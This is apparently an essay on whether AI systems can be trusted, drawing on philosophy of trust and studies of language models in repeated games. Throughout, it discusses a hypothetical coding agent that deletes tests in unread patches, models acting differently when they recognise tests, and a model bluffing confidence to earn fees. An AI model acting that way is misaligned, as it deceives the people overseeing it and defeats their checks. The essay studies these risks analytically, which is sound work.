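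Ryan would accept much of this. His example is eBay, where users rely on the website's algorithms but can trust the company. All three positions imply that the firm with the coding agent should also check the vendor. Before the year of work begins, the firm needs to know two things it can't learn from the agent's success rate on bug fixes: who pays if the agent deletes customer data, and whether the vendor must give notice before replacing the underlying model.

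Others try to show that AI systems have enough agency for people to trust them directly. Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI systems to the Berlin key, which its owner can't remove from the lock until the door is locked. Because the key helps make people lock up, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is the right kind of agency for trust, since it is unclear how far something with so little agency could be responsible for anything.

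### Trusting a rope

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust things that are not agents, such as a rope or the ground under their feet. To trust something, in his view, is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude, which means immediately accepting that it will do its job and resisting the urge to wonder whether it will. A climber relies on her rope even if she worries about it all the way up, but she trusts it only once she has stopped thinking about it and can concentrate on the rock.

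He sees trust as a way of making other people and things part of one's own agency. This helps explain why some failures of objects feel worse than disappointment. A violinist whose bow breaks mid-concert suddenly loses something she had been using almost as part of her arm. The engineer may feel a similar shock about the deleted test if she has planned months of work around the agent, even if she thinks blaming it would be silly.

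In Ferrario's account, trust saves effort on checking. Nguyen's account is similar but concerns the truster's state of mind, so an engineer who merges an agent's patch without reading it but keeps worrying about it doesn't trust the agent.

On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, so Nguyen has to reject Baier's example as a case of reliance without trust. The account also makes it hard to explain how people can trust someone while still monitoring them, which some philosophers think is possible.

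Nguyen's account gives the firm a reason to look for what its engineers no longer question. They may read every patch carefully but assume that the test suite is intact because it always has been. If so, checking more patches for coding errors might never reveal the deleted test, but comparing the number of tests before and after each patch would.

### Which concept is more useful?

The two sides may both be describing something real and disagreeing about which of the things they describe should be called "trust". In 2006, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, on the grounds that the new definition explained more. Some philosophers, including de Fine Licht and Brülde, approach trust in the same way, starting from what people need the concept for. It should mark a useful difference from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of the feelings that follow a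 breach, and leave room for distrust. Concepts that apply only to agents and concepts that also cover objects can both meet these requirements fairly well, as long as everyone knows which one they are using.

People often confuse trust with reliance. Someone might call a coding agent trustworthy because it rarely fails, and then expect it to admit its failures. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, therefore argues that governments and expert committees shouldn't use the phrase "trustworthy AI". She cites Theresa Law and Matthias Scheutz's distinction between trusting a robot to do its job well without supervision and trusting it to be sincere and ethical, and "trustworthy" can suggest either. Deroy holds public bodies to a higher standard than advertisers, and thinks they should say "reliable" unless they have good evidence that AI systems have the relevant human qualities.

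The best argument for speaking of trust in machines concerns distrust. If a machine isn't the sort of thing people can trust, then they can't distrust it either, and can only choose whether to rely on it. An engineer whose manager makes her use the coding agent doesn't have that choice, but she can still distrust it in the broader sense, by watching it constantly and doubting every report. People who can't avoid a technology seem to need a word for this. Whether the benefit of having one outweighs the confusion that worries Deroy depends on how people respond to the words, which philosophers can't settle by analysing concepts.

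Another proposal is to keep two concepts, one for trust between people and one for trust in AI. Both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, and both matter when the truster is vulnerable. Between people, the extra element might be goodwill or moral obligation. For AI, it would include fairness, transparency and respect for human control, which the European Commission's expert group listed in its 2019 guidelines. Accuracy in testing isn't enough. For example, some systems for detecting skin cancer have matched specialists in tests, but some of them perform much worse on darker skin.

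This proposal avoids treating software as if it had a conscience, and it gives the firm more to check than a success rate, such as whether engineers can understand the agent's changes and stop it when they need to. But the task definition can include these requirements in its contract, so they don't require a second concept of trust. They also have little to do with betrayal, since an agent could be fair, well documented and easy to switch off, and still delete a test when nobody was looking.

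### Replacing the word

johnswentworth (2023), in *On Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people mostly don't need the concept. He finds it strange to say "I decided to trust her", because beliefs should follow from evidence rather than from decisions. When someone tells him something, he asks what process led them to say it, and whether that process tends to produce true claims. If a friend says that a drug prevents cancer, it matters whether she read it in the news or checked the study's methods herself.

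johnswentworth's best guess is that by trust people mean an implicit contract. You agree to believe Alice, and she knows that you will punish her if her claim turns out to be false, which gives her a reason to be truthful. This is close to a repeated game. He doubts that it often works, because people say false things by accident, don't always expect punishment, and can be hard to prove wrong. The contract also gives Alice a reason to hide any mistake she later discovers.

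His question works well for the coding agent. When the agent reports that all the tests pass, the engineer can ask what produced the report. If the testing software generated it, the report is good evidence about the tests that ran, though it doesn't show that the agent left all the tests in place. If the agent wrote the report after reading part of a log, the engineer should look at the log. She can do this without deciding whether the agent is capable of honesty.

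His objection to "deciding" to trust is less convincing. One reader, commenting on *On Trust*, points out that someone who is 95% sure another person is on their side still has to choose whether to do something that will hurt them if they are wrong. The delegation threshold describes this choice. Another commenter offers a definition from security engineering, where a trusted component is one that can break the system's security guarantees. By that definition, the firm trusts the agent as soon as it hands over the database password, however nervous everyone feels. The firm would measure how much it trusts the agent by listing everything the agent can access.

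### Something to gain, with or without goodwill

The repeated-play definition also involves betrayal, but in a simpler sense than Baier's. In the trust game, the second player must have something to gain from betraying the first, but he doesn't need to have had any goodwill towards her.

Philosophers who follow Baier would therefore class much of repeated play as reliance. Ryan uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His employees may find him reliable, but he can't betray them, because they aren't counting on his goodwill. The wholesaler who is honest only to keep the grocer's business is in much the same position. Trust in Hardin's sense falls somewhere between Baier's trust and mere reliance. Margaret Urban Walker, who bases trust on what people ought to do, would judge the wholesaler more generously, because she thinks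 a person can be trustworthy for many reasons, including fear of penalties, as long as they act as they should.

Whether the coding agent has goodwill doesn't settle whether it could gain by betrayal. If every step of Ryan's argument is correct, the agent has no goodwill and nobody can blame it. But a program without feelings could still act strategically, for example by deleting tests only when it has evidence that nobody will read the patch. The engineer wouldn't be entitled to feel betrayed in Baier's sense, but she would still need to check the agent at times it couldn't predict.

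Telling the firm that it can "only rely" on the agent could therefore be misleading, because people usually associate reliance with things like thermostats. The prisoner who counted on a hostile guard to smuggle him out was also relying on him, but repeatedly testing the guard would have been a poor way to predict what he would do on the night of the escape. The prisoner needed to know what the guard stood to gain from helping him and from turning him in.

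## Whether AI systems, or the companies behind them, are strategic players

The repeated-play definition applies only if the other party could gain by betrayal and responds to incentives. A language model has no wages or business to lose, so it isn't obvious what would count as a gain for it. Researchers work around this by telling a model how many points each choice is worth, then changing the points, the partner or the number of rounds to see whether the model plays differently.

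### Models in repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. GPT-4 did best overall, and in the prisoner's dilemma it did so mostly by defecting. When its partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

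GPT-4 played differently depending on what the researchers told it about its partner. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. In a different game, both players want to choose the same activity but each has a favourite, and GPT-4's partner alternated between the two. GPT-4 could predict this pattern from the fifth round onwards but kept choosing its own favourite, so a model can predict its partner's move correctly without acting on the prediction. It coordinated better when the researchers made it predict the partner's move before choosing.

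These models knew that each game would last ten rounds. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead varied how long the models could expect a match to continue. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. The study ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which language models played against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing.

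The wholesaler's condition for honesty, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − u), applies here with u = 1, since a player caught defecting can still earn 1 a round. Against a grim-trigger opponent, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The table compares this threshold with how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
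|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated when the prospect of future rounds made it worthwhile, and almost never when it didn't. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when it had the least reason to, and the other players soon eliminated it. It made only 194 decisions in that tournament, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these three conditions once, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap between Gemini's 2% cooperation rate and GPT-4o mini's 96% is too large to put down to chance alone.

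The models also wrote a short reason for every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these reasons helped produce the moves. In a sample from all seven tournaments, about 95% of the reasons from Google's models and about 76% of those from OpenAI's models mentioned how long the match might last. But the moves are better evidence than the reasons. GPT-4o mini could mention the 75% chance of the match ending and still cooperate to build trust for later rounds, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

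Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, but human players still cooperate there 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last.

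Affonso compares Gemini's play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperative one until too few rounds remain for the reputation to be worth keeping. A partner that had seen Gemini cooperate for nine rounds would have had no warning that it would defect.

Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6, by contrast, may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. The 57% is hard to interpret because the leading models played only against fixed strategies, some of which defect a lot. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated but less than 5% of the time after a defection, so much of its decline over the ten rounds could be retaliation. Retaliation can't explain Gemini's sudden drop to zero. Each leading model also played each opponent only once per game,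 so both patterns need to be replicated.

### Imitation, wording or incentives?

A model might play like this because it imitates human writing, because the prompt's wording triggers this behavior, or because it responds to the payoffs and the number of rounds it expects. Only the last would show that incentives can restrain it.

Language models have learned from a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, including the standard advice to defect in the last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that memory can't explain their results, because their matches ended at random and nobody had written about tournaments between language models before. This rules out copying a known solution move by move, but the models could still have followed a rule of thumb such as "defect if the game is nearly over". Recognizing that the rule applies takes no calculation when a match has a 75% chance of ending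 after each round.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found signs of such rules in Qwen 2.5, an older family of models that anyone can download. Four players each had 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a common pot, which paid every player 0.4 for each token in it. People usually start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. The models' contributions stayed level or rose. They gave more when told that the game had no fixed end than when told it had one, which looks like a response to the future. But they didn't cut their contributions when told that a round was the last. Teo concludes that the models recognise the category of game and retrieve the matching behaviour, without working back from the end. The paper is a working draft about one family of models, and Gemini 3 Pro evidently can take a last round into account,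 whether or not it does so by working back from the end.

Wording also matters, at least sometimes. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes GPT-4 playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as a situation between friends. GPT-4 cited the lack of a later chance to repair its reputation as a reason to cooperate, whereas a selfish player would have taken it as a reason to defect. Akata and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 remained unforgiving under almost every change of wording they tried. They reordered and renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition.

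Some models hardly respond to payoffs. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whether cooperation was worth a lot or a little. More recent models differ widely in how much they adapt to a partner. *SODE* (2026) measured how much a model's cooperation changed with the kind of opponent it faced, and found a difference of 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for DeepSeek and 0.02 for Olmo.

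These experiments are easy to misread because a model can only respond to how long a game will last if it knows the length. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) incorrectly said that the models playing its prisoner's dilemma knew the maximum number of rounds. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never mentioned this. Models cooperated about 90% of the time right to the end, which is sensible play for someone who expects the game to continue, but would have been a remarkable failure to reason backwards from the last round if they had known when it would come.

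Experimenters can isolate the effect of a known ending by comparing a game of fixed length with one that ends at random but lasts equally long on average. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses this design. If the stakes and story are also the same, any difference in cooperation must come from whether the players know which round is last.

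To tell whether a model is calculating or following a rule of thumb, experimenters would need to use numbers close to the threshold. Suppose Payne and Alloui-Cros's game had a 60% chance of ending after each round, so that δ, the chance of another round, is 0.4. With their payoffs, cooperating against a grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5, so a player should defect. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, the minimum would fall to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 0.33, and the same player should cooperate. A model that follows a rule about short games, or the tone of the prompt, would play both versions the same way. A model that responds to payoffs would cooperate more in the second version, and should still do so if the experimenters rewrite the story around the game.

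Raising δ alone is a weaker test. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied it from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game. Most models scored best at around 0.925, where cooperation was also near its peak. Above that, some did better and others worse. This is consistent with the folk theorem, under which patient players may or may not cooperate.

For the firm with the coding agent, it may not matter much whether a model calculates or imitates someone who does, unless circumstances change. An agent that has learned from human writing to cut corners when nobody is looking will still cut them. But imitated strategic behaviour will appear in situations like those people write about and may be missing elsewhere, so the firm couldn't count on the prospect of future work to keep such an agent honest.

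Asking a model how much it trusts its partner is not a reliable way to find out. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each with another copy of itself. They tried to build trust through small talk, a prewritten friendly conversation, or instructions describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust by giving the model an 18-question scale designed for couples, offering it investments, or trying to talk it out of an opinion. A few exchanges of small talk made GPT-4o report much more faith in its partner. But the models' reported trust had little relation to how they invested or how easily they were persuaded, and in some comparisons the relation was strongly negative.

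Stakes did affect one of the three models. Before any attempt to build trust, its score for trusting investment choices fell from 58% at low stakes to 33% at high stakes, while the other two models' scores changed little. These results measure how readily a model trusts, not how it would treat someone who trusted it.

### When a model recognises a test

The prompts in these experiments were easy to recognize as games. They listed payoffs and asked for option J or option F, which is unlike ordinary work such as handling a bug report. A model that cooperates when five points are at stake may not do so when it is working with a customer database. Affonso planned versions with cover stories that disguised the game but did not run them at scale.

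Models can sometimes recognise less obvious tests as well. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They also found evidence that this awareness made covert misbehaviour less common.

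Behaving better when someone seems to be watching is close to what "strategic" means, but an AI system could do this without any plan. Developers train models on many prompts that look like tests, and a model could pick up good habits that depend on that look. In either case, results from an obvious test may overstate how well the agent behaves, but the remedies differ. If good behaviour depends on the look of a test, the firm can get an accurate result by making its trials look like ordinary work. If the agent instead reasons about who will see its work, it might search for other clues, such as whether the repository has any real customers, and the firm would have to hide those too.

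### The company as the other player

Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso doubts that the developers intended these dispositions, but a firm that upgrades its agent may still end up with a very different partner. Its good experience with the old version would then be weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

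Whether or not AI models are strategic players, the companies that sell them are. The vendor of a coding agent has profits, competitors and plans for next year, and it clearly responds to incentives. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks people should focus on these companies. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a friend's intentions, from social trust, which rests on the laws and security measures that make strangers predictable. An airline passenger doesn't know the pilot, but trusts the airline to put a well-rested one in the cockpit. Because people use the same word for both kinds of trust, he says, they come to see companies as friends. He expects them to make a worse version of this mistake with AI, since an assistant will talk like a person and have a great deal of information about its user.

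He calls internet services "double agents", which seem to work for their users while secretly working for their owners. If a chatbot recommends an airline, the user can't tell whether it found the best deal or its owner took a kickback. This is a trust game in which the first player rarely learns what the second did. The grocer's formula for imperfect detection shows how much this weakens the company's reason to be honest. Suppose a kickback would add 10% to what the company earns from a customer in a round, so that R = 1 and T = 1.1. If the customer notices one biased recommendation in ten and then leaves for good, the company has a reason to be honest as long as its δ is at least 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.91 if she notices one in a hundred, and to 0.99 if she notices one in a thousand.

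Even an attentive customer might notice very few kickbacks. Affonso cites research by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents running Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45% of purchases, while those running GPT-5.1 chose it in 6%. If honest agents can differ that much, an odd recommendation is poor evidence of a kickback. Crashes of self-driving cars are much more visible. Razin and Feigh's point that a carmaker gains nothing from a crash is compatible with Schneier's worry, because the market disciplines companies for failures that customers can see and trace.

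Schneier thinks the market won't produce trustworthy AI by itself. He wants transparency and safety laws that bind the people and companies who build and control AI, rather than the AI itself, with penalties large enough to change their behaviour. He thinks companies that run personal assistants should have a legal duty to act in their users' interest, as doctors and lawyers do. He also wants AI models built by the public, for the public, to compete with the commercial ones.

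The case for treating the company, rather than its AI, as the strategic player is stronger if the AI does whatever it is told. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents went along with 79% to 98% of dishonest requests, compared with 42% for human agents. A company that wanted its sales staff to mislead customers would have to worry about refusals and whistle-blowers, but may worry less if it used AI instead.

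A company doesn't control everything its model does. Suppose a coding agent deletes tests only in patches that nobody will read. This would earn its vendor no profit and cause it some embarrassment, so the agent would be acting strategically, but not on the vendor's behalf. A good contract with the vendor would help a firm using the agent recover its losses afterwards, but it wouldn't help the firm's engineers decide which patches to read.

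### From single answers to whole systems

In *The Levels of Trust*, an essay about AI advisers, Ben Goldhaber describes what a user might need to know. The object level concerns whether the adviser's answers are true, reliable and complete. The process level concerns how the adviser arrived at them, for instance whether the user can check its sources and whether it presents competing views fairly. The system level concerns how it would behave under different incentives and under pressure from people who want to influence it.

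Goldhaber's example is a chatbot run by a company based in Des Moines. It gives a user good advice on planning a trip to Paris until she is about to fly, then tells her to rebook for Des Moines and put all her money into Des Moines merchandise. Goldhaber compares this to a scam in which the swindler builds trust over months and then exploits it. He also imagines an adviser that is honest 99% of the time and biased in the 1% of moments that matter most. Finding nothing wrong in 299 answers would be good evidence against a 1% rate of bias if the bias fell at random, but almost no evidence if the adviser reserved it for decisions too important or too hard to check.

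The object level is close to the task definition, and repeated play matters at the system level. Goldhaber's system level is broader than Schneier's argument because the pressure can come from outside the company. If many people took voting advice from one AI system, governments would have a reason to pressure whoever ran it. He also mentions that users may lose the ability to judge advice once they stop practising, so dependence could harm them even if nobody ever betrays them.

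For the highest level of trust, Goldhaber wants developers to publish structured arguments for why an adviser is safe to trust in a given setting. Goldhaber also wants automated audits and public institutions that can verify these arguments. The firm could ask its vendor for such an argument now. A list of benchmark scores would not be an adequate reply, since it stays at the object level.

### How people treat AI partners

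People may trust an AI partner that doesn't deserve it, and they often start with generous expectations. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment, with real money, on a game in which players pick numbers and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. In the usual version, players choose from 0 to 100 and aim for two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them chose zero. They explained this by the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, by their tendency to cooperate.

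AI models may not reason as far as some people playing against them assume. Teo describes an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18 and people around 37. The models reasoned further than people do, but someone who chose zero against them would have overestimated them.

Akata and colleagues had people play against GPT-4. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to predict the person's move before choosing its own, the two coordinated more successfully, and people more often believed they were playing with another human.

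In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), 148 participants played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, some labelled as human and others as AI. A program decided whether each partner returned anything, with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that the participants didn't know. Participants treated both kinds of partner alike at first. Later they invested more often with the AI partners, mainly because they were less likely to stop investing with them after a loss. Successful investments affected their next choice in the same way for both.

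The experiment can't show whether AI or humans are more trustworthy, despite the paper's title, because the researchers set how trustworthy every partner was. It does suggest that people learned less than they should have about the AI partners. Investment in partners labelled human fell faster when the chance of a return was low, but for partners labelled AI, the chance of a return made no significant difference to how investment changed over the rounds. This looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that trust changes little when the partner's quality changes.

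People may forgive an AI partner because they see a loss it causes as a glitch, whereas the same loss caused by a person feels like betrayal. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit Bohnet and Zeckhauser's finding that people need better odds to bet on a person than on a lottery. Such forgiveness does little harm if failures are random and the partner is good enough overall. But if an agent deletes tests only in patches that nobody reads, an engineer who excuses a deleted test as a glitch will keep letting it write patches that go unread.

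## What a good record and a stated confidence can prove

Suppose an engineer has read 300 of the coding agent's patches and all of them worked. The firm now wants to merge the agent's patches without reading them. Whether 300 successes are enough depends on whether the agent might be strategic, so the same record can support either merging the patches unread or continuing to read them.

### 300 good patches

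If the agent isn't strategic, the record puts its failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, provided that future patches resemble past ones.

Now suppose the firm starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent is strategic. Let w be the probability that a strategic agent would have gone 300 rounds without betraying the firm. If both kinds of agent make honest mistakes equally often, those mistakes cancel out of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is strategic is now

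0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9).

If a strategic agent would have behaved well in every round, w is 1 and the probability is still 10%. Another thousand good patches of the same kind wouldn't change it. If a strategic agent would have slipped in 1% of rounds, w is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. A slip rate of 0.1% would leave it at 7.6%.

The firm rarely knows how careful a strategic agent would be. Suppose it splits its 10% equally between a careful kind that never slips early and a careless kind that slips 1% of the time. After 300 good patches, the total falls to 5.5%, and about 95% of that is the careful kind. The record has mostly ruled out careless agents, which the firm would have caught anyway.

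A fall in the probability that the agent is strategic can change the decision. For bugs where a bad patch would do 200 worth of damage, the delegation threshold was a 0.90 chance of success. Suppose an ordinary agent succeeds 99% of the time, while a strategic one would spoil every unread patch. If the probability of a strategic agent is still 10%, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the firm should keep its engineer. If that probability has fallen to 0.5%, the chance of success is about 0.985, and the firm should delegate.

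The task definition allows for all of this, but estimating p now requires knowing how often a strategic agent would have slipped up, which the record can't show.

### Which trials are informative

A round is evidence about whether an agent is strategic only if a strategic agent might have acted differently from an ordinary one. The strategic agent would need something to gain by betrayal and a reason to think nobody would find out. If the agent can easily fix a bug, it has no reason to delete the test. If it can't fix the bug but knows an engineer will read the patch, it has a reason to cheat but would probably be caught.

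Perhaps only five of the 300 patches met both conditions. If a strategic agent would have cheated in half of such cases, w is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the probability that the agent is strategic falls from 10% to 0.35%. Those five patches are stronger evidence than 300 rounds with a 1% slip rate. The other 295 still help estimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

The firm can create more of these cases, for example by giving the agent a bug that has no fix, in a repository set to merge patches automatically, and counting the tests afterwards. Cheating has to look safe to the agent even though the firm will check. If a strategic agent recognises four out of five trials and behaves well in those, its chance of cheating in any one trial drops from 50% to 10%. Five clean trials then reduce the probability that the agent is strategic only to about 6%, and the firm would need 33 to reduce it to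 0.35%.

For a trial to expose a defector, betrayal must also gain it more than waiting would. The defector that cooperates until its partner stops checking would pass every trial held before then, because taking a small gain now would mean losing a larger one later. So the firm should keep running trials after the handover, with temptations about as large as the real ones. This is hard with the customer database, because the firm can't sensibly offer the real one as bait, and a fake one works only if the agent can't tell it's fake.

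A failed trial isn't conclusive either. Suppose an ordinary agent would delete the test by mistake 2% of the time, and a strategic agent would delete it deliberately 50% of the time. If the firm initially thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was strategic, one deletion raises that to about 74%. That is a good reason to withdraw the agent's access to the database, but the firm would need to investigate further before concluding that the deletion was deliberate.

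### When confidence earns a fee

The firm could also go by the agent's stated confidence in each patch, provided the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when an agent earns more by sounding confident.

In the main example, a user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.5, or pay an AI agent a fee of 0.1 to attempt it. A success is worth 1 to her, so her delegation threshold is 1 − (0.5 − 0.1)/1 = 0.6. Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent can detect which, and it reports either high or low confidence.

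The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds. The strategic agent gets the fee whether or not it succeeds. After each round, the user revises her beliefs about both qualities, but she sees an outcome only if she delegated the task.

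The agent's reports affect its record. If it reports low confidence and she does the task herself, she never finds out whether it would have failed. A record of 300 successes may therefore cover only the tasks the agent chose to sound confident about, in which case she could infer little from it about the rest.

In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose the user believes that every agent reports honestly. She takes high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and delegates. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time whatever kind of agent attempts them, so she treats any failure as bad luck and thinks no worse of the agent. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore gain by falsely reporting high confidence, because it collects the fee and loses nothing if it fails.

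In Kreps and colleagues' reputation model, a single defection reveals that a player is selfish. A failed bluff in the Confidence Game reveals less, because it looks much like an honest failure.

Once the user suspects bluffing, a failure after a confident report counts against the agent. If she trusts it so much that she would delegate again anyway, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. Now suppose that one failure would end her trust but a success would preserve it. Let W be the value of later fees relative to the current one. If the agent admits that a task is hard, it gets nothing now but keeps W. If it bluffs, it gets 1 now and keeps W only if it succeeds, which has probability 0.15. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

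1 + 0.15W > W,

or W < 1.18. If later fees are worth more than that, the agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. It doesn't stop completely, because then the user would go back to treating failures as bad luck.

A strategic agent may also report low confidence to hide that a task is easy, but in equilibrium this happens only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

The user could discourage bluffing by penalizing the agent for failures as well as paying it for successes. If the user paid only for successes, a bluff on a hard task would still earn 15% of the fee on average, while admitting the difficulty would earn nothing. If the agent also had to pay 1.5 times the fee for each failure, it would profit on average from taking a task only when its chance of success was above 60%, which is the user's own threshold. The user in the Confidence Game can't impose such a penalty.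 A firm could try to write one into its contract with the vendor, but the penalty would then give the vendor, rather than the agent, a reason to be honest.

### How a language model played it

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't exaggerate by mistake. They created 100 situations by varying the user's initial beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and asked for a report on each kind of task 20 times per situation. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, even though it had been told it would probably fail the hard ones.

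The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 situations where a strategic agent should bluff on every hard task, the model did so 72% of the time. The payoffs it said it expected implied an average chance of about 68% that the user would accept a confident report, in cases where she was certain to accept it. This suggests that the model bluffed less partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept, so a model that predicted her behavior better might bluff more.

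Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would lose nearly half of the potential gains. She could discount its confident reports, but she couldn't tell which were bluffs.

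The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its report didn't need to match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore shows what one model did when given that goal, not how often ordinary coding agents exaggerate. Across five versions of the prompt, the rate ranged from 56% to 86%, so the main result is the lowest of the five.

The 68% is less certain still, because the model played only the first round. The researchers assumed that a strategic agent would always claim high confidence in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The user was also a mathematical rule for updating beliefs perfectly, so a real person might lose more or less.

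In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence in its answers, once when asked plainly and once as part of the game. In the game, its average confidence rose from 82% to 86% and its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. The gap between them grew from about 10 percentage points to 19, and nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the drop in accuracy. The researchers couldn't explain the drop.

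When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time if asked plainly, but only 74% of the time in the game. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 100%. So if the firm tests an agent's calibration when nothing depends on the answer, it may misjudge what the agent will report when its confidence decides who does the work.

In longer dealings, the firm could detect a habit of exaggerating. With the game's numbers, an honest agent's confident reports are followed by success 85% of the time. For an able agent that also bluffs on every hard task, the figure is 71%. Over a hundred confident reports, that difference would be hard to attribute to luck, but two rounds are too few to detect it. An agent that saved its bluffs for a few important tasks would be much harder to catch, for the same reason that a clean record can't rule out a careful betrayer.

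### Arguing from how an agent decides

Abram Demski studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for an AI safety mentoring programme, he argues that it is hard to generalise from observations of intelligent agents because they can break otherwise robust patterns, often deliberately. A general who has attacked at dawn fifty times may attack at midnight because the enemy now expects him at dawn. Demski therefore thinks a safety technique needs an explicit argument, with stated assumptions, for why it will work.

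He starts with an agent's trust in its own later self, which he considers simpler but already difficult. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. For example, if an agent respects limits on its access today, the firm might want it to have no motive to remove that restraint tomorrow.

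Some ways of making decisions don't tile. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands on heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands on tails, you get $100, but only if the predictor thinks you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a plan to pay is worth $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10, and under the most popular decision theories you should refuse. An agent that follows one of those theories doesn't trust itself in Demski's sense, because before the flip it would want to change its later self into one that pays.

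Updateless decision theory avoids this problem. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses a complete plan in advance, and it can achieve anything it could by modifying itself later if it puts the same behaviour in the plan. This assumes that rewards depend on what agents do and not on how they think.

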